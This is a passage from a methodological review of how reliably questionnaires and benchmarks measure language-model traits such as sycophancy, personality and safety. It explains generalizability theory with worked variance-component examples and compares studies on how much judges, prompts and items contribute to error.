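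Each model answered each statement once at temperature zero, and the proprietary models received each statement in a new conversation. The link between keying and consistency also held for the open models when earlier statements stayed in the prompt. Meyer and colleagues found similar results when they left out reverse-keyed statements with negations, so difficulty with negation does not explain the pattern.

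Their equation also leaves out some ways of answering, such as a preference for the middle of the scale, which is neither a trait nor a bias in one direction. A tendency to give socially desirable answers counts as trait in this analysis, because it depends on what the items say. A model that answers so as to appear calm will disagree with "I worry about things" and agree with "I keep my cool", just as a calm respondent would. Balanced keying therefore cannot remove social desirability, and a balanced scale with a high alpha may still measure it.

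In that example, "wants" is only shorthand for a trained tendency. Knowing about that tendency could be useful, but a researcher should not interpret it as several separate personality traits.

### Tests of authoritarianism, sexism and racism

Internal consistency has also varied widely in tests of attitudes that matter for safety. In *AuAu*, Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) gave 17 models 15 questionnaires on authoritarianism and related attitudes, repeating each statement ten times. Alpha and omega were above 0.7 for some scales but unsatisfactory for others, including the Very Short Authoritarianism scale.

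Einwiller and colleagues suggest that scales covering several aspects of authoritarianism transfer less well to language models. The share of reverse-keyed items may also matter, and so may scale length, since alpha tends to be lower on short scales. Comparing scales without accounting for length and keying can't separate these explanations.

Response bias can also affect the main result of such a test. Einwiller and colleagues report how often a model gives an authoritarian answer and treat 0% as the score of a respondent without authoritarian views. But on a balanced scale, a model that agrees with every statement would give authoritarian answers half the time. It would appear strongly authoritarian even though the content of the statements had no effect on its answers.

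The researchers also checked whether the questionnaires predicted replies to 1,000 realistic requests for writing about political issues. The table gives the correlations across 14 models.

| Test format | Correlation with realistic replies | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Statements with fixed answer options | 0.01 | −0.47 to 0.61 |
| Choices in described situations | 0.56 | −0.05 to 0.86 |
| Statements with open-ended answers | 0.65 | 0.02 to 0.91 |

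The intervals are too wide to rank the formats with confidence. Still, the first and last rows used the same statements, so the fixed answer options may be part of the problem.

Jung, Lutz and colleagues studied tests of sexism, racism and morality in 17 models (*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, 2026). Reliability was moderate when they varied the items and prompts, but the scores did not match the models' behaviour in practical tasks. In some cases the correlation was negative, so a developer who chose the model with the better test score could have ended up with one that behaved worse.

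### Would tests built for language models do better?

Many statements in human questionnaires make little sense for a language model. Meyer and colleagues give the example "I like to go to parties", which presupposes a body and a social life. More broadly, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) conclude in *LLMs Aren't Human* that models' answers to personality tests do not fully meet any of six defining characteristics of personality.

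In *Personality Without Persons?* (2026), the same researchers tested whether better items would help. They assessed five Big Five questionnaires for content validity, or how well the items represent what the test should measure. Items they had adapted for language models could reach an adequate standard, but the original items, written for humans, did not.

When 244 models from 49 families took the best questionnaire, two problems remained. Differences between models made up only 3% of the variance in scores, so the scores hardly distinguished the models. Scores on four of the five traits also correlated at 0.92 or more, so those four scales measured almost the same thing. Social desirability is a plausible reason, because comparisons of models before and after alignment training showed a shift towards desirable traits. A scale for any one of those four traits could have a high alpha while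 measuring little that is specific to that trait.

Adapting the wording therefore doesn't ensure that the traits suit language models. None of Contreras's five traits, which came from statements written for language models, correlated significantly with the Big Five after correction for multiple comparisons. This supports looking for new traits, although Contreras's scales predicted behaviour poorly despite their high alphas.

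Kocielnik and colleagues asked models narrower questions about their intentions in one task. When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the answers correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average across tests of risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty. The Big Five scores were almost unrelated to behaviour in the same tests.

For sycophancy, much of this success came from the questionnaire itself. The models deferred 43% of the time after a version that asked about deferring to others when uncertain, but never after a version about independent judgment. Without either questionnaire in the conversation, they deferred 55% of the time, and the correlation between their stated intentions and their behaviour fell to −0.07. For honesty, the correlation was still 0.53 in separate conversations. Even a questionnaire written for a specific behaviour therefore needs a separate check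 for each trait.

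## How can the total error be divided among its sources?

Most of the studies described so far changed one condition at a time, such as the wording or the judge. With generalizability theory, researchers can estimate the effects of several conditions from one set of scores, then predict how reliable a different design would be. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues worked out the theory's main features in 1960 and 1961 for tests given to people (Brennan, 2003, *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*).

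### The universe of acceptable measurements

People who use a score usually don't care about some details of how the tester obtained it. Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam (1965), in *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance*, give the example of a child's intelligence test score, which a psychologist interprets the same way whether Smith or Jones gave the test and whether the child took it on Tuesday or Friday. All the measurements that the investigator would accept make up a universe, and their average is the universe score, which replaces the true score of classical test theory.

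A facet is a condition of measurement that could have been different. For a sycophancy score, the facets might be the item, the prompt wording, the judge and the run. The models are not a facet because they are the object of measurement. As with replications in the classical model, the investigator decides which conditions belong in the universe.

Two facets are crossed if every condition of one occurs with every condition of the other, as when every judge rates the answers to every item. They are nested if each condition of one has its own conditions of the other, as when each item has its own judges. Runs are usually nested within items, because if every answer comes from a new conversation, the third answer to one item has no special connection with the third answer to another.

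A facet is random if the investigator wants the score to hold for other conditions of the same kind, and fixed if every replication would use the same conditions. *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) gives the example of an invented writing test with three essay topics and two raters. The test's reliability is 0.74 if the topics are treated as a sample of the many the tester could have set, and 0.88 if they are the only topics of interest.

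Whether a facet is fixed or random is often debatable. In *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, Huebner, Skar and Huang analyse 419 pupils' texts that two raters scored on eight scales, such as spelling and organisation. The scales are a fixed facet if they cover everything that matters about a text, and a random one if another expert could have chosen a different eight. At least one facet must be random, because there would be no error if nothing changed between replications.

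*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats items and prompts as random but judges and temperature as fixed. Messing reasons that researchers usually choose a judge deliberately, and that a temperature is more like a dose than a sample. A developer who wants a score that would hold with another competent judge should treat judges as random, as the examples below do.

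### What each component means

Suppose every model (m) answers every item (i) under every prompt (p), and every judge (j) rates the answers. Generalizability theory writes each rating as a sum of effects:

X = average + m + i + p + j + mi + mp + mj + ip + ij + pj + higher interactions + noise

A single letter stands for a main effect, which stays the same across the other conditions. A pair of letters stands for an interaction, which is what a particular combination adds beyond its two main effects. The effects are uncorrelated, so their variances, called variance components, add up to the total variance.

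| Component | Example for a sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| Model | Model A flatters more than model B overall |
| Item | Poems draw more flattery than medical questions from every model |
| Prompt | One wording of the instructions raises every model's score |
| Judge | One judge gives every answer a higher rating |
| Model × item | Model A flatters mostly about poems, model B mostly about business plans |
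| Model × prompt | A request to be brief lowers model A's score but not model B's |
| Model × judge | One judge is lenient towards model A's style |
| Item × prompt | One wording increases flattery about poems but not about business plans |
| Item × judge | One judge counts praise for a poem as flattery, and another doesn't |
| Prompt × judge | One wording produces longer answers, which one judge rates higher |
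| Higher interactions | One judge is lenient towards model A, but only about poems |
| Noise | The same combination gets a different rating on the next run |

A design with four crossed factors has 15 variance components apart from pure noise. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) estimates 15 components for a set of automatic essay scorers, using 14,400 scores (300 writers, two tasks, six ways of encoding the text and four ways of turning the encoding into a score). Each combination has only one score, so the 15th component mixes the four-way interaction with noise. A researcher has to repeat each combination to separate the two.

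### Estimating the components by hand

A table with one facet, the prompt, is enough to show the method. Suppose four models take the same sycophancy test under three prompts, and the table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each model flatters the user under each prompt.

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27 | 27 | 39 | 31 |
| B | 27 | 39 | 45 | 37 |
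| C | 39 | 45 | 45 | 43 |
| D | 43 | 49 | 55 | 49 |
| Average | 34 | 40 | 46 | 40 |

The calculation starts with the interaction. If the effects of models and prompts simply added up, each score would equal the model's average plus the prompt's average minus the overall average of 40. For model A under prompt 1, that is 31 + 34 − 40, or 25. The actual score is 27, which leaves a difference of 2. Across the three prompts, the differences are 2, −4 and 2 for model A, −4, 2 and 2 for model B, 2, 2 and −4 for model C, and zero throughout for model D. Their squares add up to 72. Dividing by (4 − 1) × (3 − 1), or 6, gives 12 for the model × prompt component, including any noise.

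The models' averages (31, 37, 43 and 49) have a variance of 60, but not all of that comes from real differences between models. Each average covers three prompts, so the leftovers, which have a variance of 12, would alone give the averages a variance of 12/3, or 4. The model component is therefore 60 − 4, or 56.

The prompts' averages have a variance of 36. Each average covers four models, so the leftover variance contributes 12/4, or 3, to that figure. Subtracting it gives a prompt component of 33.

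Textbooks write the same calculation in terms of mean squares (MS). The mean square for models is the variance of their averages times the number of prompts, or 180, and the one for prompts is the variance of their averages times the number of models, or 144:

- Var(mp) = MS(mp) = 12
- Var(m) = (MS(m) − MS(mp)) / number of prompts = (180 − 12) / 3 = 56
- Var(p) = (MS(p) − MS(mp)) / number of models = (144 − 12) / 4 = 33

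With more facets, the models' averages contain more kinds of error, so there is more to subtract. Translated from people and raters to models and judges, Brennan's formula for models crossed with items and judges is:

Var(m) = (MS(m) − MS(mi) − MS(mj) + MS(mij)) / (number of items × number of judges)

The formula adds the last mean square because the two before it both contain the leftover error, so subtracting them removes that error twice. In one of Brennan's exercises, with five items and six raters, the result is (6.20 − 1.60 − 0.26 + 0.16) / 30, or 0.15.

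Many researchers now use restricted maximum likelihood instead. This method finds the components that would make the observed scores most probable, after allowing for the averages estimated from the same scores. For a complete table like the one above, it gives the same estimates as the mean squares, as long as none of those estimates is negative. It can also handle incomplete tables, such as one in which some models refused to answer some items.

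Bayesian models start from a range of plausible values for each component and narrow it with the data, producing a distribution for each component instead of one number. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) draws repeatedly from such distributions and calculates the reliability for each draw, so the uncertainty about the components carries over to the reliability. In an example from Stanford AIMS Lab, the range for the differences between models was still wide with one yes-or-no answer per model and item.

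### Relative standing and absolute level

The distinction between consistency and absolute agreement in an intraclass correlation carries over to designs with several facets. For ranking models, error means every interaction that involves the model. The generalizability coefficient, G, is:

G = Var(m) / (Var(m) + relative error variance)

Suppose instead that a developer will release a model only if it flatters in fewer than 45% of scenarios. The main effects of items, prompts and judges are then also errors, and so are the interactions among those facets. The dependability coefficient, Φ, is:

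Φ = Var(m) / (Var(m) + absolute error variance)

In the example, the relative error variance with one prompt is 12 and the absolute error variance is 33 + 12, or 45. G is therefore 56/68, or 0.82, and Φ is 56/101, or 0.55. Averaging over three prompts divides both error variances by three, which raises G to 0.93 and Φ to 0.79.

A prompt that adds six points to every model's score doesn't change the gaps between models, so it lowers Φ but not G. With one prompt, the standard error is √12, or 3.5 points, for a model's standing relative to the others, and √45, or 6.7 points, for its absolute score.

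The prompt's main effect drops out of G only if every model gets the same prompt. If each laboratory tests its own model with its own prompt, a prompt that inflates scores raises only one model's score. The relative error variance is then also 45, and G falls to 0.55.

How much error a pass-or-fail decision can tolerate also depends on the limit. Brennan describes a version of Φ that adds the squared distance between the average score and the limit to both the top and bottom of the fraction. With an average of 40% and one prompt, a limit of 45% gives (56 + 25) / (56 + 25 + 45), or 0.64. A limit of 60% gives 0.91, because few models score close enough to it for the error to change the decision.

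The same label can cover different error components. Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter includes the item component in the denominator of what it calls a generalizability coefficient in one place but leaves it out in another, so readers should check which components a paper has counted as error.

Like any reliability coefficient, G can also be low because the models barely differ. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports a G of 0.60 for one safety dimension and at least 0.80 for every other dimension. It attributes the low value to nearly all the models' scores being close to the maximum, rather than to disagreement between raters.

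### Planning a measurement

A design study uses the estimated components to predict the reliability of a measurement before anyone pays for it. Averaging over several conditions of a facet divides that facet's components by the number of conditions. For models ranked on a crossed set of items, prompts and judges, the relative error variance is:

Var(mi) / items + Var(mp) / prompts + Var(mj) / judges + noise / scored answers

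Suppose a pilot study gives these components:

| Component | Variance |
|---|---|
| Model | 0.04 |
| Model × item | 0.10 |
| Model × prompt | 0.02 |
| Model × judge | 0.02 |
| Run-to-run noise | 0.30 |

With 20 items, one prompt, one judge and one run, the relative error variance is 0.10/20 + 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.30/20, or 0.06. G is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.06), or 0.40. The next table compares this with other designs.

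| Items | Prompts | Judges | Runs | Scored answers per model | Relative error variance | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 0.0600 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 200 | 0.0465 | 0.46 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 200 | 0.0420 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 200 | 0.0285 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 200 | 0.0205 | 0.66 |

Noise is by far the largest component, but ten runs help little because one run already averages the noise over 20 answers. The prompt and the judge contribute 0.02 each, and more runs or items cannot reduce these contributions. Even an unlimited number of runs would raise G only to 0.47. A design with five prompts and two judges requires the same 200 scored answers as ten runs but raises G to 0.66. No other crossed design with 200 answers raises G much higher.

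In the last row, the model writes a new answer for each judge. If both judges rate the same 100 answers instead, the model writes half as many, and G falls to 0.65 at worst.

Nesting can raise G further if new items are easy to produce. Suppose the researcher writes 200 items and asks each one once, dividing them evenly among the combinations of five prompts and two judges. The model × item variance is now divided by 200 instead of 20, and G rises to 0.71. With five judges instead of two, G reaches 0.80 with the same 200 answers per model. Every model must get the same items with the same prompts and judges, or the main effects will distort the ranking.

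For absolute levels, the researcher also needs the variances of the main effects. If these are 0.05 for items, 0.01 for prompts and 0.03 for judges, and the facets do not interact with one another, the design with 20 items, five prompts and two judges has a Φ of 0.50. Differences in the judges' severity contribute 0.015 of the absolute error variance of 0.04, so adding judges would reduce the error most.

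The Spearman–Brown formula from classical test theory predicts how lengthening a test changes its reliability, treating all error as one kind. If a test has a reliability of 0.40, the formula predicts that doubling the number of items will raise it to 2 × 0.40 / 1.40, or 0.57. With these components, going from 20 items to 40 raises it only to 0.44, because the errors from the prompt and the judge stay the same. Brennan shows a smaller discrepancy, in which the formula predicts 0.85 and the correct figure is 0.82.

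The example also assumes that the 0.30 residual is pure noise. If 0.10 of it came from a four-way interaction that recurs on every run, ten runs would give a G of 0.44 instead of 0.46, while the design with five prompts and two judges would still give 0.66. Varying the conditions is therefore safer than repeating them when part of the residual may be interaction.

### A facet held constant hides its error

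The components above also show why reported reliabilities can differ so much for one test. Take the design with 20 items and one prompt, judge and run. Different reliability studies would let different conditions vary, and would get these results:

| What changes between measurements | Usual name | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Test-retest reliability | 0.85 |
| Items and run | Cronbach's alpha | 0.80 |
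| Judge and run | Agreement between judges | 0.65 |
| Items, prompt, judge and run | G | 0.40 |

Cronbach's alpha is the generalizability coefficient (G) of a design in which models and items are the only factors. If the whole study uses one prompt and one judge, their interactions with the models are counted as real differences between models. The two interactions add 0.02 each to the true model variance of 0.04, so the apparent model variance is 0.08. The remaining error variance is 0.02, which gives an alpha of 0.80, compared with a G of 0.40 when the interactions are counted as error.

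Brennan (2017) calls this "the problem of one" in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*. Larger samples don't solve it, and neither does repetition with a different single prompt each time. A testing company may find that two raters agree closely on each of many essay topics, but each correlation treats its topic as fixed, so the average correlation is also too high. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) makes the same point about agreement between raters who score one topic.

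Confidence intervals can also mislead when a study uses only one judge model and one prompt. Messing simulated studies in which judge models compared pairs of chatbot replies, and took the average over three judges and five prompts as the correct value. Intervals from one judge and one prompt should have contained that value 95% of the time. They did reasonably well with 100 comparisons per study, but with 2,000 they contained it only 78% of the time. The additional comparisons narrowed the interval around the average for that particular judge and prompt, which can differ from the correct value.

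The remedy is to study at least two conditions of every facet the investigator wants to generalise over. Brennan suggests even a small extra study can help separate the components. Messing recommends a small pilot that crosses the conditions likely to vary in practice.

### When the estimates are uncertain

A variance estimated from a few models or judges is very imprecise. If the true scores follow a normal distribution and the measurements have no error, the 95% confidence interval for the variance between models runs from 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate with five models, and from 0.61 to 1.9 times with 25. With two judges, the interval for the variance in judge severity runs from 0.2 to about 1,000 times the estimate. Two judges are enough to show that judges differ in severity, but too few to predict how much a third would differ from them.

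Gringras calculated G for a composite of four safety benchmarks using at most six models. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The composite could therefore be anywhere from useless to quite good for ranking models, and Gringras advises against using it to decide whether to release a model.

Variance estimates from mean squares can also be negative, which is impossible for a true variance. If the prompts' averages in the hand-worked table had a variance of 2 instead of 36, the prompt component would be 2 − 3, or −1. Researchers usually replace such an estimate with zero, as *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* does. The zero means the component is too small to distinguish from noise in these data. In a small study, this is only weak evidence that the component is really small.

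### Yes-or-no outcomes

When answers are scored 1 or 0, the amount of noise depends on how often the model shows the trait. If a model flatters with probability P, the variance of a single answer is P × (1 − P), which is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.05 at 95%. A single noise component for all models is therefore only an average, and a test with high overall reliability can still fail to separate models whose scores are all close to 0% or all close to 100%.

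The scale also affects the interactions. If a new prompt adds 1 to the log-odds of flattery for every model, a model at 50% moves to 73%, while a model at 95% moves to 98%. This is a main effect on the log-odds scale, but it looks like a model × prompt interaction on the percentage scale. Researchers can fit a mixed model on the log-odds scale to see whether their conclusions depend on the scale. When Messing did this for a test of general knowledge, differences between items were still the largest source of error, but the share from prompts rose from 2.7% to 6.1%.

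### Prompts chosen by hand

The formulas assume that the researcher draws the conditions of each random facet at random from the universe. Brennan says this is rarely if ever literally true, but is a useful idealisation in most circumstances. The prompt components will be too small if the researcher's prompts cover too narrow a range of wordings, and too large if some of the prompts change the task.

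Researchers disagree about which changes alter the task. *Knowledge without Wisdom* treats three kinds of prompt as a sample of common strategies: a basic prompt, one that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and one that imitates document retrieval. Messing would treat a switch from direct answers to step-by-step reasoning as a separate factor in the design, because it may change what the test measures.

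A single unsuitable prompt can account for most of the error variance. Messing wrote five prompts for the general-knowledge test, but one left out the instruction to answer with a letter. As a result, many answers were cut off before the model gave a letter. Messing excluded that prompt. Including it and marking the cut-off answers wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the error variance from 2.7% to 70%.

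## Which sources of error have proved largest?

The largest source of error differs between studies. It was the judge models in a safety test and the questions in a general knowledge test. Prompts have accounted for anything from under 1% to over a third of the variance. These percentages depend heavily on what each study measured, which conditions it varied, and whether it divided up the variance of single answers or of averages.

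### Judge models in a safety test

Messing measured how much a safety score depends on how the answers are judged. Four models each answered 36 requests from the AILuminate safety benchmark, three from each of 12 categories such as hate speech and self-harm. After dropping three refusals, Messing had 141 items, each a request with one fixed answer. Three judge models each labelled every item safe or unsafe eight times under every combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures. This produced 50,760 verdicts and cost about $12.

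In the latest version of the paper, the judge panel accounts for 43.8% of the variance of the average safety score. The item × judge interaction adds 16.7% and the prompt × judge interaction 12.4%, so nearly three quarters of the variance involves the judges. Prompt wording alone accounts for less than 0.5%.

About 94% of the verdicts were "safe", and the judges agreed on most items. They disagreed about a small group of borderline answers, such as refusals that one judge considered adequate and another didn't.

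An April 2026 version of the paper instead divided up the variance of single verdicts, and the item × judge interaction was the largest component, at 43.9%. The two results are compatible because averaging over 141 items divides the interaction component by 141 but leaves differences in judges' overall severity unchanged. Based on the shares of 16.7% for the interaction and 43.8% for severity, the interaction component would be about 54 times as large as the severity component in a single verdict.

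The choice of components also affects the advice on how to reduce error. In the April version, Messing projected that doubling the number of items would reduce the variance by 38.7%, more than any other change. But Messing treated the judges as fixed, so the formula left out differences in their overall severity. In the latest version, the judge panel and the prompt × judge interaction together make up 56.2% of the variance. Adding items reduces neither, so doubling the number of items could remove at most about 22% of the variance.

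The April version also estimates that using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would lower the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. The full design, with five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions, would lower it by only a further 3%, at 120 times the cost of the simplest design.

More capable judges did not agree more. In a separate check, Messing compared the share of variance from the item × judge interaction across three panels. The share was 23.8% for the original panel, 28.3% for three open-weight judges, and 60.6% for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Weak judges are therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement.

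These percentages leave out the tested models' own sampling noise, because the four models answered each request only once and the eight repetitions were repeated verdicts on the same answers. The judges' share is therefore larger than it would be in a test that generated new answers.

The percentages are also not reliability coefficients, because Messing estimated one average across all four models' answers, which leaves no true variance between models to compare with the error. A ranking of the four models would depend on judges' leniency towards particular models, which this analysis does not separate from other disagreements about particular items.

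### Questions in a knowledge test

Messing found a different pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that needs no judge because every question has a correct answer. In the April version, differences between questions accounted for 43.4% of the variance and prompts for 0.5%.

A simulation then compared three ways of spending the same budget on a pool of 200 questions. Asking each question three times under one prompt wasted most of it. Asking each question once under one prompt worked better, but the estimate stopped improving when the questions ran out. The best plan used all the questions first and then spent the rest of the budget on more prompts, which halved the typical error of the accuracy estimate. Even a small error from the choice of prompt matters once a researcher has no more questions to add.

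Messing suggests that the main source of error is generally variation in question difficulty when answers can be checked against a key, and disagreement between judges when scoring requires judgement. Most trait scores from samples of behaviour require judgement, but Messing studied only a few tasks, all in English.

Messing simulated a developer who tries ten configurations of a political ideology rating task and reports the best result. This selection raised the score by 0.26 points on a five-point scale. Averaging over eight prompts reduced the increase by 12%, while averaging over three judges reduced it by 30%.

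Averaging can also bring scores closer to human judgments. Nine people rated 50 answers about political institutions. Individual combinations of judge, prompt and temperature agreed with the human majority 76.3% of the time on average, ranging from 66% to 84%. Averaging over judges and temperatures raised agreement to 80%.

### Benchmarks and scaffolds

Gringras tested whether safety scores hold when a model works inside a scaffold, a program that controls what the model receives and what happens to its output. In the main study, six models answered questions from four benchmarks covering social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy and refusals. They answered either directly or through one of three scaffolds, which let the model use simple tools, added a critic, or split each question into smaller tasks. The analysis divided the variance in 60,112 scored answers, each marked safe or unsafe,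 as follows.

| Source | Share of variance (%) |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1 |
| Model × benchmark | 1.9 |
| Model | 1.5 |
| Scaffold × benchmark | 1.5 |
| Model × scaffold | 0.5 |
| Scaffold | 0.5 |
| Everything else | 77.6 |

The last row consists mostly of differences between questions within a benchmark and chance variation in single answers. The benchmark component is large partly because the sycophancy questions were so hard that models resisted the user's opinion in only 33.8% of direct answers. If every model is tested on the same four benchmarks, the benchmark component does not affect their ranking, but the model × benchmark interaction does.

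Gringras calculated G, with benchmarks and scaffolds as random facets, to find out whether a composite of the four benchmarks could rank models. He had to leave out Gemini 3 Pro because another version of Gemini had answered its sycophancy questions. G was 0.251 for the other five models. The estimated variance between models was 0.00069, or a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points, so this G implies an error of about 4.5 points in a model's standing relative to the others. The model × benchmark interaction was the largest component, at 58.8% of the random variance.

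The 95% confidence interval for G runs from 0 to 0.879. Gringras calculated it by recomputing G on 10,000 random draws of five models from the original five, with repeats allowed. Any given model is missing from about a third of these draws (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Claude Opus 4.6 was safe in 80.5% of its answers overall, while the other four models ranged only from 66.8% to 70.5%. The models therefore barely differ in draws without Opus, but differ a lot in draws that include it more than once. Much of the interval's width probably comes from whether Opus is in the sample.

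The large number of answers makes each model's score more precise, but the variance between models still has to be estimated from five scores.

The estimate of G also changed with the analysis. Removing the sycophancy benchmark raised it to 0.58, and a method that could include the incomplete Gemini data gave 0.37. The estimate was zero before Gringras excluded faulty records. All three intervals had a lower bound of zero. The projected G with eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks is 0.51, so nearly half of the variance in composite scores would still be error.

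### Seven models scoring the same texts

Judges can disagree even about tasks that seem simple. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) used seven models from different companies as judges to score 1,946 transcripts of managers answering analysts' questions on 13 measures, including sentiment, uncertainty and integrity. Each model received the same instructions and ran at temperature zero.

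On average, differences between transcripts made up 34.4% of the variance. Overall differences between the scoring models made up 33.4%, and the remaining 32.2% came from noise and from differences between models that were specific to particular transcripts. The transcripts' share was 74% for sentiment but only 13% for integrity.

The average of all seven models had a mean G of 0.84 and a mean Φ of 0.72. It ranked the transcripts fairly well on most measures, but the scores themselves depended more than the rankings did on which models were in the panel. The gap was wider for uncertainty, with a G of 0.90 and a Φ of 0.65.

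Two models can cite the same evidence in a transcript and score it differently. In a call by the retailer Best Buy, the managers discussed import tariffs. OpenAI's model gave the call 0.75 for political risk and cited the tariffs. Alibaba's model also mentioned the tariffs but gave the call zero. The two models apparently applied different standards for what counts as political risk.

More explicit instructions did not solve the problem. For one measure, the models had to count specific details, such as names and dates, and divide by the number of words. The transcripts accounted for only 4% of the variance in this ratio, the lowest share for any measure. The models reported word counts ranging from about a tenth of the true number to more than twice that number. When Boustanifar and Mansouri substituted the true word counts, the average rank correlation between models rose from 0.23 to 0.47.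 A trait defined as a ratio, such as disclaimers per 100 words, would be safer if ordinary software counted the words.

### Prompts in creative and teaching tasks

Prompts had a much larger effect in a study of creativity. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle. Each model answered ten prompts 100 times. A program rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5 and counted them for a second score, fluency.

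| Source | Originality (%) | Fluency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9 | 51.3 |
| Prompt | 36.4 | 4.2 |
| Model × prompt | 12.1 | 10.8 |
| Variation between runs | 10.6 | 33.7 |

The 36.4% reflects more than the error from rewording. Four of the prompts differed from the basic one only in minor ways, such as a paraphrase or spelling errors. Five others used strategies meant to make the answers more original, such as giving the model a creative persona or telling it to avoid generic ideas. None of the prompts was meant to change the number of ideas, which may explain why they had so little effect on fluency.

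A large prompt component also does not necessarily make a ranking less reliable. If every model answers the same prompt once, these components give a G of 0.64 for originality and 0.54 for fluency. Originality ranks the models more reliably, even though prompts affect it far more, because its scores vary less between runs. Both figures apply only to plastic bottles, since the study used no other object.

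*Knowledge without Wisdom* reports a very small prompt component in the variance of a different quantity, the squared error of a rating. In that study, 16 models rated transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching. The error was the difference between a rating and a measure of how much the teacher's pupils had learned.

The prompt's main effect had a median share of 2% of the variance, and the model's had 7%. The largest component, at 24%, combined the four-way interaction with noise. The interaction between model, aspect of teaching and transcript came next, at 19%, so models differed mainly in which lessons they misjudged.

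The prompt's small share is uncertain (95% interval 0% to 58%) because the study used only three kinds of prompt. The shares also can't go into the formula for G, since they describe how far ratings are from an outside outcome. A model that gave identical ratings on every run could still have large errors of this kind.

### Personality and persona scores

Few studies have divided the variance of personality or persona scores among several sources. In *Stable Personas*, the persona explained 92.3% of the variance in self-ratings and the wording explained 0.5%. For judge models' ratings, the figures were 89.5% and 0.6%.

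Wording accounts for a much larger share of the variance within a single persona. For the moderate persona, that share is about 40%, calculated from the average self-ratings under the three wordings (15.1, 19.3 and 21.1) and the overall standard deviation of 3.99.

In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) found much larger prompt effects in 13 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each model took on five personas and answered two questionnaires, the Big Five Inventory and a test of three socially undesirable traits. The researchers also used five versions each of the persona's wording, the instructions, the statement and the answer symbols, such as 1 to 5 or A to E. Combining these with the five personas gives 3,125 prompts for every statement.

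One study recorded the probability of each answer and measured how far probability had to move along the five-point scale to turn one prompt's set of probabilities into another's. For the Big Five statements, two equivalent prompts for the same persona differed by about 0.5 to 1.05 points on average, depending on the model. In most models, changing the instructions or the option symbols had more effect than paraphrasing the persona or the statement. For a substantial share of statements, these four kinds of change together explained more variation than the choice of persona did.

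The personas themselves may partly explain the difference from *Stable Personas*. Schwager and colleagues used everyday descriptions, such as a 28-year-old who enjoys photography and yoga and puts off financial reviews. Such a description gives little indication of how to answer "Is talkative", and they acknowledge that their personas may contain too little information about the traits. They also analysed single statements, so their results do not show how much of the variation would cancel out in a trait score.

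Sampling noise can also obscure differences between personas. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) measured seven features of writing style in models playing assigned personas, with three samples per persona. On average across the features, the persona accounted for 50.5% of the variance in the most consistent model and 16.6% in the least consistent, and sampling noise accounted for the rest. These figures may not apply to trait ratings, since they describe writing style.

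*CoMPASS* (2026) measures something closer to a safety trait. It uses conversations with four simulated users to test whether models encourage users to form a one-sided emotional attachment to them. The tested model and the planned course of the conversation explained 42.8% of the variance in the overall score. Of the remaining variance, the simulated user accounted for 3.1% and the run for 17.9%, while 78.9% was unexplained.

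The researchers had decided in advance to call the effect of the simulated user negligible only if its standard deviation was below 15% of the residual standard deviation. The ratio was 20%, so the effect failed this test even though it accounted for only 3.1% of the variance. Because variance is the square of the standard deviation, a modest effect looks smaller as a share of variance than as a ratio of standard deviations.

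None of these studies crosses models, questionnaire items, prompts and runs in one design. Little is therefore known about how much each source contributes to the error in an ordinary personality score, with no assigned persona.

### The main results compared

The percentages in this table have different denominators, so they show which component was largest within each study but are not directly comparable across studies.

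| Study | Object of measurement | Conditions varied | Largest component | Prompt alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messing, safety | None (one average for 141 fixed answers) | Items, judges, judge prompts, temperatures, repeated verdicts | Judge panel, 43.8% of the variance of the average | Under 0.5% |
| Messing, knowledge | Models' accuracy | Questions, prompts, temperatures, runs | Questions, 43.4% | 0.5% |
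| Gringras, single answers | Six models | Benchmarks, scaffolds | Benchmark, 15.1%, apart from the residual | Not separated |
| Gringras, composite | Five models | Benchmarks, scaffolds | Model × benchmark, 58.8% | Not separated |
| Haase and colleagues, originality | 12 models | Prompts, runs | Model, 40.9% | 36.4% |
| Haase and colleagues, fluency | 12 models | Prompts, runs | Model, 51.3% | 4.2% |
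| Boustanifar and Mansouri | 1,946 transcripts | Scoring models | Transcript, 34.4% on average | Not varied |
| *Knowledge without Wisdom* | Squared errors in lesson ratings | Models, prompts, aspects of teaching, transcripts | Four-way interaction and noise, 24% | 2% |
| *Stable Personas*, self-ratings | Personas | Models, prompts, conversations | Persona, 92.3% | 0.5% |
| Schwager and colleagues | Five personas | Instructions, option symbols, wording of persona and item | Differs between models and items | Often more than the persona |
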